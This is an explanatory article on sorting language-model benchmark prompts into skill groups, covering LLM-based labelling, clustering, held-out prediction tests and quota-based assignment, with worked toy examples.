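# Grouping benchmark prompts by the skills they demand: methods, and how well the groups predict model performance

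## Why an average score hides what a benchmark tests

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts, each a question or an instruction, with a rule for scoring the answers. Evaluators usually report the result as an average, most often the share of prompts that a model answers correctly. But the prompts in a benchmark usually require different skills, such as arithmetic or knowledge of constitutional law. Skill grouping means sorting prompts by the skills they require. An evaluator can then score each skill separately and, if the groups are good, estimate how a model will do on prompts it hasn't been tested on. Because benchmarks now contain thousands of prompts, researchers mostly use language models and clustering algorithms to sort them.

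Models with nearly equal average scores can differ widely on particular skills. Across twelve benchmarks, the accuracies of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2024, were within 0.4% of one another. Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, divided the same prompts into "skill-slices", sets of prompts that share a skill. On average, Gemini 1.5 Pro was 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. The overall scores would therefore mislead a chemist or a lawyer comparing the models. These two gaps are among the largest in a comparison of hundreds of skills, so luck has probably inflated them somewhat, though each slice held at least 100 prompts.

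The same thing happens inside a single benchmark. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that on MATH, a collection of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of the prompts about counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those about using trigonometry to analyse geometric relationships. Newer models are just as uneven. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) pools several benchmarks of how AI affects its users. GLM-5.2 ranked near the bottom on the pooled positive metrics but first on the positive metrics of one component, the Creativity Support Index. Parts of the overall ranking also changed when the evaluators gave every benchmark equal weight.

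### The result matrix

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Three models answer six prompts:

- P1: the molar mass of glucose
- P2: the mass of water that forms when 4 grams of hydrogen burn
- P3: a country's population density, given its area and population
- P4: the chemical symbol for tungsten
- P5: the capital of Mongolia
- P6: the longest river in Africa

The first three prompts require calculation, and the last three require recall. A result matrix has a row for each model and a column for each prompt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The three columns on the right are averages over parts of each row.

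| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | All prompts | Calculation | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4/6 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 | 1/3 | 3/3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

Models A and B both average 67%, but A answers every calculation prompt correctly, while B answers only one in three. C has the best average but is the wrong choice for someone who only needs calculation.

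If *w* is the share of calculation prompts in the benchmark, a model's average is

average = *w* × (calculation score) + (1 − *w*) × (recall score).

Here *w* is one half. If the designer had written nine calculation prompts and three recall prompts, and the skill scores had stayed the same, A would have scored 83% and C 75%. The ranking flips once *w* passes two thirds, even though neither model has changed. An average score therefore depends on both the model and the designer's choice of prompts.

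Real matrices are much larger. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEval*, work with 3,811 models and 9,523 prompts, about 36 million entries.

Even when the average is split by skill, a model's low score on one group may mean that it lacks the skill, or only that those prompts are hard. Shang, Tang and He (2026) make this point about plain averages in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, and it also applies to the average within a group. GPT-4o mini's 49.1% on trigonometry is weak evidence that trigonometry is its particular weakness without evidence that other models do better on those prompts. Comparing two models on the same group is safer than comparing one model's scores on two groups.

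An average score also doesn't help predict whether a model will answer a particular prompt correctly. If a model solves 79.8% of the problems in a mathematics competition, the average predicts a 79.8% chance of success on both the easiest problem and the hardest. The standard measure of such forecasts is the AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plain average has an AUC of exactly 50% for any one model, the same as guessing, because it assigns every prompt the same number.

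### Skill and topic

A skill is something a solver must be able to do to answer a prompt. "Attribute" is a wider word for any label on a prompt. Two common attributes are the subtask, which is what the prompt requires the model to do (classify, calculate, summarise), and the domain, which is what the prompt is about (chemistry, contract law). Moayeri and colleagues describe this as a contrast between "how" a model must operate and "what" the prompt addresses. A reader can usually tell the "what" from reading the prompt, but often has to work through a solution to see the "how".

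A prompt's topic doesn't determine the skills it requires. P2 and P4 are both chemistry questions, but P4 requires a model to have learned that tungsten's symbol is W, which it can't work out by reasoning. P2 requires a derivation in which the model writes the reaction, converts grams to moles, and converts back. P3 covers a different subject from P2 but uses much of the same procedure.

In the invented matrix, grouping the prompts by topic would hide the difference between models A and B that grouping them by skill shows. Each model gets two of the three chemistry prompts (P1, P2 and P4) and two of the three geography prompts (P3, P5 and P6) right, so A and B have identical scores on each topic.

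Solving a problem also takes domain knowledge, so discarding topics would be a mistake. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses 35 abilities for mathematics. Some are domain knowledge, such as algebra or geometry, and others are cognitive processes, such as multi-step problem solving. A prompt can carry labels of both kinds. The chemistry version has 58 abilities.

### Two kinds of evidence

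Researchers can group prompts by their wording or by how models perform on them. Grouping by wording can be done before any model has answered, and it produces named groups. But two similarly worded prompts may be difficult for different models.

Grouping prompts by model performance is closer to what an evaluator cares about, but it mixes skill with difficulty. In the matrix above, P1 and P6 have identical columns because all three models got both right. Given only these results, an algorithm would group the question about the molar mass of glucose with the one about the longest river in Africa. The columns might differ if the matrix included more models, some of them weaker. A new prompt also can't be grouped this way until several models have answered it.

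The work then has five steps. An annotator, now usually a language model, labels each prompt with the skills it needs. When prompts need several skills at once, the annotator can record the labels in a table of zeros and ones called the Q-matrix. An algorithm groups the prompts or their labels. The evaluator scores each model on each group, checks that the groups don't just reflect wording or chance, and uses the scores to predict results on unseen prompts. Methods that group prompts by performance alone don't use labels, so the evaluator has to name the groups afterwards.

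### From labels to groups

Letting a language model name skills freely produces far too many labels. Arda and colleagues did this for their 9,523 prompts and got 13,276 different phrases, many of them near-duplicates. Grouping such phrases requires a measure of how similar they are.

An **embedding** is a list of numbers (768 in this case) that a trained model produces from a text, so that texts with similar meaning lie close together. Closeness is usually measured by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists treated as arrows, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In the embedding that Moayeri and colleagues use, "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" have a similarity of 0.95. The choice of text to embed matters a good deal. An embedding of the whole prompt reflects its subject matter, which would tend to place P2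 closer to P4. Zeng and colleagues instead embed a short description of the skill, and they instruct the model that writes it not to mention the prompt's specific content.

**Bottom-up merging**, or agglomerative clustering, starts with every label in a group of its own and repeatedly joins the two closest groups. Suppose, to keep the sums short, that an embedding is a single number, and that four labels sit at these positions:

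- computing molar mass: 1
- computing reaction masses: 2
- computing population density: 5
- recalling element symbols: 9

The closest pair, 1 and 2, merges first, at distance 1. The distance between two groups can be the average distance over all pairs with one member in each. By this measure, 5 (population density) is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5 from {1, 2} and 4 from 9, so it joins the other calculations. The last merge adds 9, at distance (8 + 7 + 4)/3 ≈ 6.3. A dendrogram is a drawing of the merges and their distances. Cutting it between 3.5 and 6.3 gives two groups, calculation and recall.

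**K-means** starts with a chosen number of centres, one for each group. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The result can depend on where the centres start. If they start at 2 and 9, the four labels split into {1, 2, 5} and {9}, as before. If they start at 1 and 5, the labels split into {1, 2} and {5, 9}, which puts population density in the same group as element symbols.

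The **silhouette score** rates a finished grouping. For each point, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own group and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*), which runs from −1 to 1, and a point alone in its group scores 0. The average over all points is high when groups are tight and far apart. It is 0.38 for {1, 2, 5} and {9}, and 0.49 for {1, 2} and {5, 9}, so the split that mixes calculation with recall scores higher. The score measures the geometry of the embedding, which may not reflect the skills the prompts demand.

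Arda and colleagues found the same problem on real data. With 50 groups, bottom-up merging had a silhouette score of 0.053, compared with 0.144 for K-means and 0.160 for a third algorithm. Yet its groups gave the best predictions of model results at every number of groups they tried, and they kept that method.

### Three ways to hold out data

A claim that skill groups predict performance means little unless the reader knows which data the predictor was trained on. Researchers commonly hold out part of the data in one of three ways.

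The mildest test hides individual model-prompt results scattered across the matrix. If model A's result on prompt P2 is hidden, the predictor can still use A's other five results, along with B's failure and C's success on P2. It can therefore estimate both the model's ability and the prompt's difficulty.

Hiding whole prompts removes a column, so the predictor has no model's result on P2 and has to judge its difficulty from the wording or from skill labels. Many methods cannot do this. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain answers by a solver's ability and a prompt's difficulty, normally estimates a prompt's difficulty from the answers to that prompt. In the tests by Arda and colleagues, a standard model of this kind predicted single results best, with an AUC of 86.2%, but could not predict results on new prompts.

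Hiding a whole benchmark removes many related prompts at once, because prompts from one benchmark tend to share a format, a range of difficulty and a set of skills. The remaining data may contain no example of a skill that the hidden prompts require.

Arda and colleagues ran all three tests on one method, which used 100 skill groups. Its AUC was 81.7% when single results were hidden, 72.2% when whole prompts were hidden, and 46.9%, no better than guessing, when two whole benchmarks were hidden. Hiding those benchmarks left 15 of the 100 skills with no training prompts, but this explains only part of the failure, because most of the hidden prompts needed only skills that did have training data. The whole-prompt test was also slightly easier than one with entirely new prompts, because the skill groups were built from the text of all the prompts, including those whose results were hidden.

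A predictor of model performance can work on benchmarks it wasn't trained on. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 prompts on 18 scales of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. They then trained a predictor for each of 15 models on these ratings and an estimate of how hard each answer is to guess. The average AUC was 84% on held-out prompts and 75% on held-out benchmarks. A predictor that used embeddings of the prompts' text reached 81% on held-out prompts but only 48% on held-out benchmarks, so testing on held-out prompts alone would have missed most of the difference between the two methods. The embedding-based predictor had presumably learned what hard prompts look like in the benchmarks it was trained on.

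Predictions for a new benchmark also depend on how closely it resembles the old ones. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of 77% to 86% across benchmarks, slightly below the 80% to 89% they get within one, but all three of their main benchmarks test mathematics. Shang and colleagues trained on one of 11 varied sets of questions at a time and tested on the others. Predictions of which models would solve a given question partly carried over, but predictions of which questions a given model would solve fell much closer to guessing. Rough similarity does not guarantee accurate predictions either. *JE-IRT* (2025) left out ten benchmarks one at a time, and prediction accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU fell substantially, although its questions pointed, on average, in a moderately similar direction to the rest.

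### Taxonomies written in advance

The groups described so far are derived from the prompts. The alternative is to choose the skills first and then sort the prompts into them. Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) do this in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, with 91 subskills in 14 broad areas. They call the areas "domains", but most are abilities rather than subjects. Perception, attention and memory form a "primitive" layer. A "constructed" layer above it holds five areas, including reasoning and theory of mind, and an "integrative" layer holds six, including planning and moral reasoning.

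The researchers drew on the science of human cognition, collecting recurring concepts from textbooks while ten assistants searched fifty years of literature for definitions and tests. They excluded abilities with no counterpart in a language model's behaviour, such as fine motor control. They placed an area in a higher layer if it develops later in humans or builds on the areas below, though they treat these relations as hypotheses about models. The areas overlap, so one piece of work can have several labels.

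Fang and colleagues have so far applied the scheme to research papers, not to prompts or model results. Language models labelled 15,934 papers from four conferences. Two cognitive scientists checked 50 papers, and agreement on the areas reached a kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Reasoning was studied directly in 21.3% of the papers, while six areas, including creativity and moral reasoning, were each studied directly in under 2%.

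Those near-empty areas are the best argument for writing the list first, because an algorithm that groups existing prompts cannot find a skill that no prompt tests. However, a list written first fits the existing prompts less well. In 10 of the 14 areas, a single subskill applied to at least 90% of the papers, so it did little to distinguish them. The four memory subskills are working, episodic, procedural and prospective memory. None of these is memory for facts, so a question about the chemical symbol for tungsten has no obvious place among them. Groups drawn from the prompts can be as narrow as "computing molar mass", and their names need not be vaguer than an expert's. A language model that compared the 100 skills of Arda and colleagues with the Common Core, the American school standards for mathematics, rated the two almost equally clear, at 4.07 and 4.14.

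Zhang and colleagues use a language model to generate a list of abilities from the prompts. Experts then revise the list against school curricula and a standard classification of learning goals, before the model assigns each prompt its final labels.

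## Labelling each prompt with the skills it needs

Anyone using a language model to label prompts with skills must first choose whether it reads the question alone, a worked solution, a judge's comments on another model's response, or a scoring rubric.

### What the labelling model reads

Labelling from the question alone takes the least work, since it needs only one short reply per prompt and no answer key. But many skills only show up in a solution, so the model may label a question about burning hydrogen "chemistry" and miss the unit conversions. The model may also answer the question instead of listing any skills. GPT-4o did this on about 4% of prompts when Moayeri and colleagues told it to list the skills without answering.

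A worked solution lays out the intermediate steps, but the labelling model usually has to write it, which makes the output longer and more expensive, and mistakes in the solution can lead to wrong labels. Ozyurt, Feuerriegel and Sachan (2024), in *Automated Knowledge Concept Annotation and Question Representation Learning for Knowledge Tracing*, used worked solutions to label mathematics exercises from two online learning platforms. Their model solves each exercise, lists the skills, and then matches the skills to the steps. A different language model preferred these labels to ones written without a solution 86.9% of the time on one platform and 75.9% on the other, although on the second platform it more often judged the labels written without a solution to be more specific. Arda and colleagues found no overall preference in a similar comparison on harder mathematics and science questions,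 so writing out solutions doesn't reliably improve the labels.

An answer key helps catch bad solutions. *Personalized Exercise Recommendation with Semantically-Grounded Knowledge Tracing* (2025) gives the model the known answer and tells it to add an error flag if its own solution reaches a different one. For prompts such as chat requests, Zeng and colleagues show the labelling model a reference response instead of having it solve the prompt. They ask for a single phrase, so that phrase has to cover everything the response required.

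A judge's comments on a response show what a particular model did well or badly, but the evaluator has to collect and judge responses first, and the labels may depend on which model wrote the responses. *CRAFT* (Gupta, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics, which list separate requirements for a good answer, and derives one skill from each requirement. A model can therefore pass on one skill and fail on another within the same prompt. This is the most precise option, but someone has to write the rubrics, and the judge has to apply them consistently.

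### The early method for mathematics

In *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 name the skills needed for two collections of mathematics problems. They mainly wanted to learn whether a language model can identify the skills it uses, and whether that could help it solve problems.

GPT-4 first gave every training problem one skill name and a reason for it. It produced about 500 names for 7,000 grade-school word problems from the GSM8K benchmark and about 5,000 for 7,500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. Many were too narrow to be useful. For example, it labelled a question about a triangle whose area equals its perimeter "understanding_of_triangle_properties_and_circle_radius_calculation", which might never fit another problem.

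GPT-4 then merged similar names into broader ones, 22 for GSM8K and 117 for MATH, and relabelled each training problem with one of them. The triangle question's new label was "understanding_of_triangles". The merging was imperfect, and the final GSM8K list has both "multiplication_and_addition" and "addition_and_multiplication".

To test the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 pick the most relevant skill for each new problem and then showed it solved examples with the same label. GPT-4 solved 53.9% of the MATH test problems this way, compared with 50.3% when the examples only shared a topic, such as algebra. GPT-4's labels also helped Mixtral 8x7B, a weaker model, which solved 28.4% with skill-matched examples and 26.1% with topic-matched ones. The labels evidently carry some information beyond the topic, but the experiment doesn't test whether they help predict which models will fail.

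Didolkar and colleagues labelled each problem with only one skill, partly to keep the merging simple, but acknowledge that problems often need secondary skills. In one of their examples, the model applied the right counting method but got the number of diagonals in a hexagon wrong. If the problem were labelled only with counting, this error would be recorded as a counting failure.

### Skill-slices, step by step

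Moayeri and colleagues wanted to label each prompt with several skills and to combine benchmarks. They instructed GPT-4o to solve each prompt in steps, using only one skill per step. For each step, GPT-4o writes down the skill, the evidence it relied on and a conclusion. The instructions include a complete example so that a simple program can extract the skills from the reply.

The labelling model also has to give each skill at least three names, from coarse to fine. In a question about sheet music, for example, the step that identifies the clef gets "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition", under the heading of perception. Coarse names apply to more prompts, so scores averaged over those prompts are steadier, but they describe less precisely what a model can do.

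The question about burning hydrogen, P2 in the invented example, might come out like this:

| Step | Conclusion | Labels, coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O | knowledge; chemistry; writing balanced equations |
| 2 | 4 g of hydrogen is 2 moles, at 2 g per mole | reasoning; unit conversion; converting mass to moles |
| 3 | 2 moles of hydrogen give 2 moles of water | reasoning; proportional reasoning; applying mole ratios |
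| 4 | 2 moles of water weigh 36 g, at 18 g per mole | reasoning; unit conversion; converting moles to mass |

The table has twelve labels, nine of them distinct, so P2 belongs to nine groups. The question about population density might also belong to the "proportional reasoning" group, but not to the "converting mass to moles" group.

Moayeri and colleagues ran the procedure on 46,000 prompts from 12 benchmarks. Eleven combine images with text, and the other is MMLU-Pro, a harder, text-only successor to MMLU. GPT-4o produced 202,000 steps and 690,000 labels, of which 128,000 were distinct. Only 278 of the distinct labels applied to at least 100 prompts, the minimum the researchers set for a skill-slice.

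The researchers merged near-duplicate skill names, defined as those whose embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and gave each merged group the name closest to its centre. They repeated the merging two or three times, until at most 0.5% of the group names were still that close to another. This raised the number of large groups from 278 to 332, because some small groups passed 100 prompts once combined. They chose a strict threshold because a looser one would put more varied skills together, and no single name would describe them well.

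Pooling the benchmarks also yielded 51% more groups than forming groups within each benchmark separately, because a skill that is rare in each benchmark can still appear in 100 prompts across all twelve.

On a sample of 1,195 prompts, the researchers compared this procedure with simply asking GPT-4o for a list of skills. Labelling from solutions gave 9.98 skills per prompt on average, and the plain request gave 6.32. Labelling from solutions also produced more skills of a useful size, with 491 that applied to between 100 and 250 prompts, compared with 288 from the plain request. But the plain request didn't ask for several names per skill, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the solutions.

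### Are the labels right?

Because no answer key exists for skills, Moayeri and colleagues had other models check GPT-4o's labels. Each model was given a prompt with a list of skills and marked which were relevant. Half the skills were GPT-4o's labels for that prompt. The other half were decoys drawn at random from the labels for the whole collection, excluding any that closely resembled a real label for the prompt. Without decoys, a model that marked every skill as relevant would appear to be a perfect checker.

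The three checking models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, confirmed 94.1% of the real labels on average and rarely accepted a decoy. People who checked 640 skills found 95.7% of the labels relevant and agreed with the models 92.8% of the time.

The confirmation rate was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had answered the prompt correctly. This matters because benchmarks are most useful when they are hard, and the labelling model will often get hard prompts wrong. The result is plausible, since a model can make a mistake while using the right skills. In one of the researchers' examples, GPT-4o misread the notes on a stave, but the question did require reading notes. Likewise, the label "arithmetic" is still correct if the model makes an arithmetic mistake. A solution that takes the wrong approach from the start is more worrying. Moayeri and colleagues warn that the result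 may not hold on harder benchmarks, and they recommend repeating the check on every new set of prompts.

The decoys make the test fairly easy, because a skill drawn at random from 46,000 prompts will usually be unrelated to the question. The test would catch "treble clef recognition" on a contract-law prompt, but it is a weaker check on labels that are nearly right, such as "applying mole ratios" on a problem that only needs a unit conversion.

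It also doesn't show that the list of skills is complete. When other models labelled the same prompts, their lists only partly matched GPT-4o's. Moayeri and colleagues consider missing labels less harmful than wrong ones, because a group's average stays accurate if the omissions are random. But the omissions may not be random. A labelling model could tend to overlook a skill in prompts where it appears in an unfamiliar form, and those prompts may be the hardest in the group.

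The labels capture information that the wording of a prompt doesn't. The researchers took 20 skills from one benchmark and, for each, retrieved the 20 best-matching prompts from another. Matching by skill label found relevant prompts 18% to 45.5% more often than matching by embeddings of the question or image, by the benchmark's own categories, or by GPT-4o's descriptions of the content. However, GPT-4o both wrote the skill labels and judged which prompts were relevant.

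### Do group scores carry over to other prompts?

The skill-slices revealed gaps between rival models and large gaps between successive versions of the same model. On many legal skills, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly 50% more accurate than its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. A finding like this is useful only if it holds for prompts outside the group.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this by **routing**, which means choosing a model for each prompt. They had three to choose from: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a given prompt they looked up each model's accuracy on the skills the prompt needs, leaving out the result on the prompt itself, and combined these accuracies into one score:

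score of model *m* = Σ (*a*ₘₖ / *n*ₖ) ÷ Σ (1 / *n*ₖ)

Here *a*ₘₖ is the accuracy of model *m* on skill *k*, *n*ₖ is the number of prompts in that skill's group, and the sums run over the prompt's skills. Smaller groups get more weight because they tend to be more specific. If a model scores 70% on a skill with 100 prompts and 50% on a skill with 1,000, its combined score is 68%. The prompt goes to the model with the highest combined score.

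Routing was up to 3.2% more accurate overall than using any one of the three models for every prompt. On MMLU-Pro it reached 62.9%, while the single models scored between 56.1% and 59.5%. This is encouraging because MMLU-Pro is text-only, and most of the prompts behind the skill scores came from benchmarks with images.

On seven of the 12 benchmarks, at least one of the single models did better than routing, though several of these benchmarks are small. The published figures, weighted by the number of prompts, put routing about 1.4 percentage points ahead of using the best single model for each benchmark, with most of that lead coming from MMLU-Pro. This suggests that routing does more than learn which model is best on which benchmark. However, only one prompt was held out at a time, so the skill scores always drew on other prompts from the same benchmark.

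A second test was closer to predicting performance on a new benchmark. The researchers split each skill group into its MMLU-Pro prompts and its prompts from the multimodal benchmarks, then computed each model's accuracy on both parts. Across skills, the two sets of accuracies correlated at 0.79 or higher for all three models, so a model that did well on a skill with text mostly did well on it with images too.

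This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some skills may be hard for every model. Suppose two models both score 90% on reading tables and 40% on integration, on both kinds of benchmark. The correlation across skills would be perfect for each model, but the groups would show only that integration is hard, not which model to prefer. A stricter test would subtract the average accuracy of all models on each skill from each model's accuracy on that skill, then correlate what is left.

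*TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds groups from model results. To examine one model, it looks for groups on which that model scores well below its own average. To compare several, it looks for groups with an unusually wide gap between the best and worst models. A group on which every model scores equally badly would count as a weakness of each, but would show no gap between them.

Routing avoids this problem because a skill that was equally hard for all three models would lower their scores by the same amount and leave the choice of model unchanged. The small improvement from routing is therefore better evidence than the much more striking correlation that the groups capture real differences between models.

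### When a prompt needs several skills

If a model answers 72 grams to the hydrogen question, it has probably used the mass of a hydrogen atom, 1 gram per mole, instead of the mass of the molecule, 2 grams per mole. That gives 4 moles of hydrogen and so 4 moles of water, which weigh 72 grams. The equation, the mole ratio and the final conversion were correct. But the benchmark records only that the answer was wrong, so the failure lowers the model's score in all nine groups that contain the prompt.

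The effect can be large. If every step is necessary and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances for each step. Take a model that gets steps 1, 3 and 4 right 95% of the time but step 2 only 60% of the time. Its chance of answering correctly is

0.95 × 0.60 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.51.

If all the prompts labelled "writing balanced equations" were like this one, the model would score 51% on a skill it has almost mastered. It would get the same score for "converting mass to moles", because the two groups would contain the same prompts. The evaluator couldn't identify which skill caused the failures by averaging the results in any way, and would need prompts that require one skill without the other.

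In practice, skills overlap less completely, and the prompts in a large group also need a variety of other skills. A low average score is then some evidence that a model lacks the skill the group is labelled with, though weaknesses in the other skills can also lower it. Comparing two models on the same group controls for differences in difficulty but doesn't remove this problem. A model that is worse at unit conversion will also look worse at balancing equations when the prompts need both. Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead on "computing molar mass" might also come partly from other skills that those prompts need.

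Results for a single prompt can show how skills combine. Arda and colleagues estimated which models had mastered each skill, then looked at a puzzle about people trading books, which requires keeping track of a sequence of events and of who holds which object. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 33% or 22% for models with only one, depending on the skill, and 10% for models with neither. A low score on this prompt could therefore come from weakness in either skill.

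Arda and colleagues found a different pattern in a writing task labelled with two skills, meeting a word count and adapting dialogue into Urdu. Accuracy was 97% among models with only the word-count skill, 42% among those with only the Urdu skill, and 93% among those with both. They conclude that either skill is enough. A simpler explanation also fits these results: the task depends mostly on the word-count skill, and the Urdu skill hardly matters. A list of relevant skills doesn't show whether a prompt needs all of them or how much each contributes.

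Labelling from solutions partly solves this problem because it ties each skill to a step with its own conclusion. A language model can turn that conclusion into a short **probing question**. For step 2 above, it might write "How many moles are there in 4 grams of hydrogen gas?", which a model can answer without balancing an equation.

Moayeri and colleagues did this for 60 skills: the 20 with the lowest accuracy, the 20 with the highest and 20 from the middle. They took 20 conclusions per skill, had each model answer every probe five times, and used GPT-4o to check whether the answers contradicted one another. A model that contradicts itself must have been wrong at least once, so the check doesn't need an answer key. Models contradicted themselves more often on skills where their group accuracy was low, with a correlation of −0.675. On some skills, including counting objects and judging where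 someone is looking, every model contradicted itself more than half the time.

This supports the group scores, but the figure probably overstates the relationship, because choosing skills from the top, middle and bottom of the range tends to produce a stronger correlation than choosing them at random. Part of the correlation may also reflect skills that are hard for every model, as with the correlation between benchmarks.

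Probing is more useful for interpreting a low group score. If a model scores badly on a group and also gives contradictory answers to the probes, it very likely lacks the skill. If its answers are consistent, it may instead lack another skill that the same prompts require, or it may be consistently wrong, which this check can't detect. Since probing takes many more model calls than scoring the groups, Moayeri and colleagues suggest using the group scores to find skills the model may lack and probing only those.

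## Extracting a short list of subtasks and domains

Moayeri and colleagues used free-form labelling and got 128,000 distinct labels, nearly all too rare to form a useful group. An evaluator can avoid this by first writing a short list of perhaps 20 entries, then having a model match each prompt to entries on the list.

*QualEval* (2024), by Murahari, Deshpande and colleagues, is an early example. A language model reads the benchmark in batches, proposes subtasks and domains, prunes the proposals to a short list, and rates how relevant each entry is to each prompt. An optimisation step then uses the ratings to assign subtasks and domains to each prompt. For P2, the question about burning hydrogen, the subtask might be "calculating a quantity" and the domain "chemistry". An evaluator can use both labels to check whether a model that fails P2 also tends to fail other calculations, other chemistry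 questions, or both.

Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version of QualEval to compare it with their method, because Murahari and colleagues had not yet released the code. This version extracts a single list of skills, and the settings below come from it.

### Discovery and pruning

The program splits the prompts at random into batches of at most 20. GPT-4o mini reads each batch with its reference answers and lists the high-level skills that the prompts require. The program joins these lists and cuts the combined list into pieces of 80 skill names. The model reduces each piece to 20 names by merging related ones, and the program joins the results. The cutting and merging repeat until only 20 names remain.

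A set of 4,000 mathematics problems would make 200 batches. If the model named ten skills per batch, the list would shrink from 2,000 names to 500, then 140, then 40, then 20.

This process will probably drop rare skills. A skill that 10 of the 4,000 problems need can appear in at most 10 of the 200 batches, and in every round the model is instructed to merge related skills into broader ones. The model also receives only the skills' names, not the number of problems that need each one, so it can't distinguish a skill needed by hundreds of problems from one needed by two.

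### Assignment by linear programming

GPT-4o mini then rates how heavily each prompt uses each of the 20 skills, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (heavily), and briefly explains each rating. For 4,000 prompts, this produces 80,000 ratings.

**Linear programming** is a method for finding the values that make a weighted sum as large as possible while obeying a set of linear constraints. Let *r*ᵢₖ be the rating of prompt *i* on entry *k*, and let *x*ᵢₖ be 1 if the program assigns the prompt to that entry and 0 if it doesn't. With *N* prompts and *c* entries per prompt, the problem is to maximise

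Σᵢ Σₖ *r*ᵢₖ *x*ᵢₖ

subject to

- Σₖ *x*ᵢₖ = *c* for every prompt *i*
- Σᵢ *x*ᵢₖ ≈ *q*ₖ for every entry *k*
- 0 ≤ *x*ᵢₖ ≤ 1.

The first constraint gives every prompt the same number of entries, which is two in Zeng and colleagues' version. The second is a balancing constraint. It gives each entry a quota in proportion to its total rating:

*q*ₖ = *cN* × *R*ₖ / Σⱼ *R*ⱼ, where *R*ₖ = Σᵢ *r*ᵢₖ.

In practice, "≈" means an upper and a lower limit around the quota. The third constraint permits fractions, but if the limits are whole numbers, at least one optimal solution contains only zeros and ones.

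Four prompts from the invented benchmark are enough to solve a case by hand. Suppose the list has two entries, calculating and recalling facts, and each prompt goes to one of them. The ratings might be:

| Prompt | Calculating | Recalling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: molar mass of glucose | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| P2: water from burning hydrogen | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| P3: population density | 5 | 1 | 4 |
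| P4: symbol for tungsten | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| Total | 16 | 11 | |

The quotas are 4 × 16/27 ≈ 2.4 for calculating and 4 × 11/27 ≈ 1.6 for recalling. Both round to 2, so each entry must get two prompts. The last column shows how much the sum rises when a prompt is put under calculating instead of recalling. P3 and P2 have the largest gains, so they go under calculating, and P1 and P4 go under recalling. The sum is 5 + 5 + 3 + 5 = 18. The next best choice, which puts P1 and P3 under calculating, gives 17.

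Without quotas, each prompt would go to the entry with its higher rating, for a total rating of 20, and P1 would count as a calculation. The quota moves P1 to the recall group despite its rating of 5 for calculation. Rounding is not the main cause, because without P1 the recall group would be 39% below its unrounded quota.

Moving P1 from calculation to recall also changes the models' scores. In the invented result matrix, model B gets P1 right and P2 and P3 wrong, so its calculation score falls from 1/3 to 0/2. Model A gets P1 right and P4 wrong, so its recall score rises from 0/1 to 1/2.

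Requiring the same number of entries for every prompt also causes errors. If the number is two, P4 would need a second entry even though it requires only one fact, and the list for P2, which takes four steps, might omit a skill it needs.

### Quotas when skills are very uneven

Each entry receives at least one point from every prompt, even unrelated ones. This makes the quotas more equal than the real frequencies, and the distortion grows with the length of the list.

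The real frequencies of skills can be very unequal. *OmniTaskonomy* (Ge, Qin and colleagues, 2026) sorted 9,444 questions about images into 25 skills without quotas, and its groups range from 20 questions to 1,542. Suppose a model rated these questions perfectly, giving 5 to the one skill that each question mainly needs and 1 to the other 24. A skill that *n* questions mainly need would then have a total rating of 9,444 + 4*n*. If each question were assigned one skill, the skill's quota would be (9,444 + 4*n*)/29.

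| Skill | Questions that need it | Quota |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 1,542 | 538 |
| Locating a target in the image | 468 | 390 |
| Naming part of an object | 54 | 333 |
| Assigning categories to image regions | 20 | 328 |

About 1,000 counting questions would have to go to other groups. The smallest group would be 94% unrelated questions, more than 300 of them, so its average score would barely measure the skill. Loosening the quotas somewhat would help a little, but quotas loose enough to allow a group of 20 questions instead of 328 would hardly constrain group sizes.

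Starting the scale at 0 would solve this idealised case, because irrelevant questions would add nothing to the totals. Real ratings would still contain stray 2s and 3s, which add up over thousands of prompts.

Quotas can stop a vague entry from taking one of the two places on every prompt. For example, "applying mathematical reasoning" might get a 5 on every prompt. If the other 19 entries averaged 2, its quota would limit it to about 23% of the prompts. But deleting the vague entry seems the better remedy when skills are known to be uneven.

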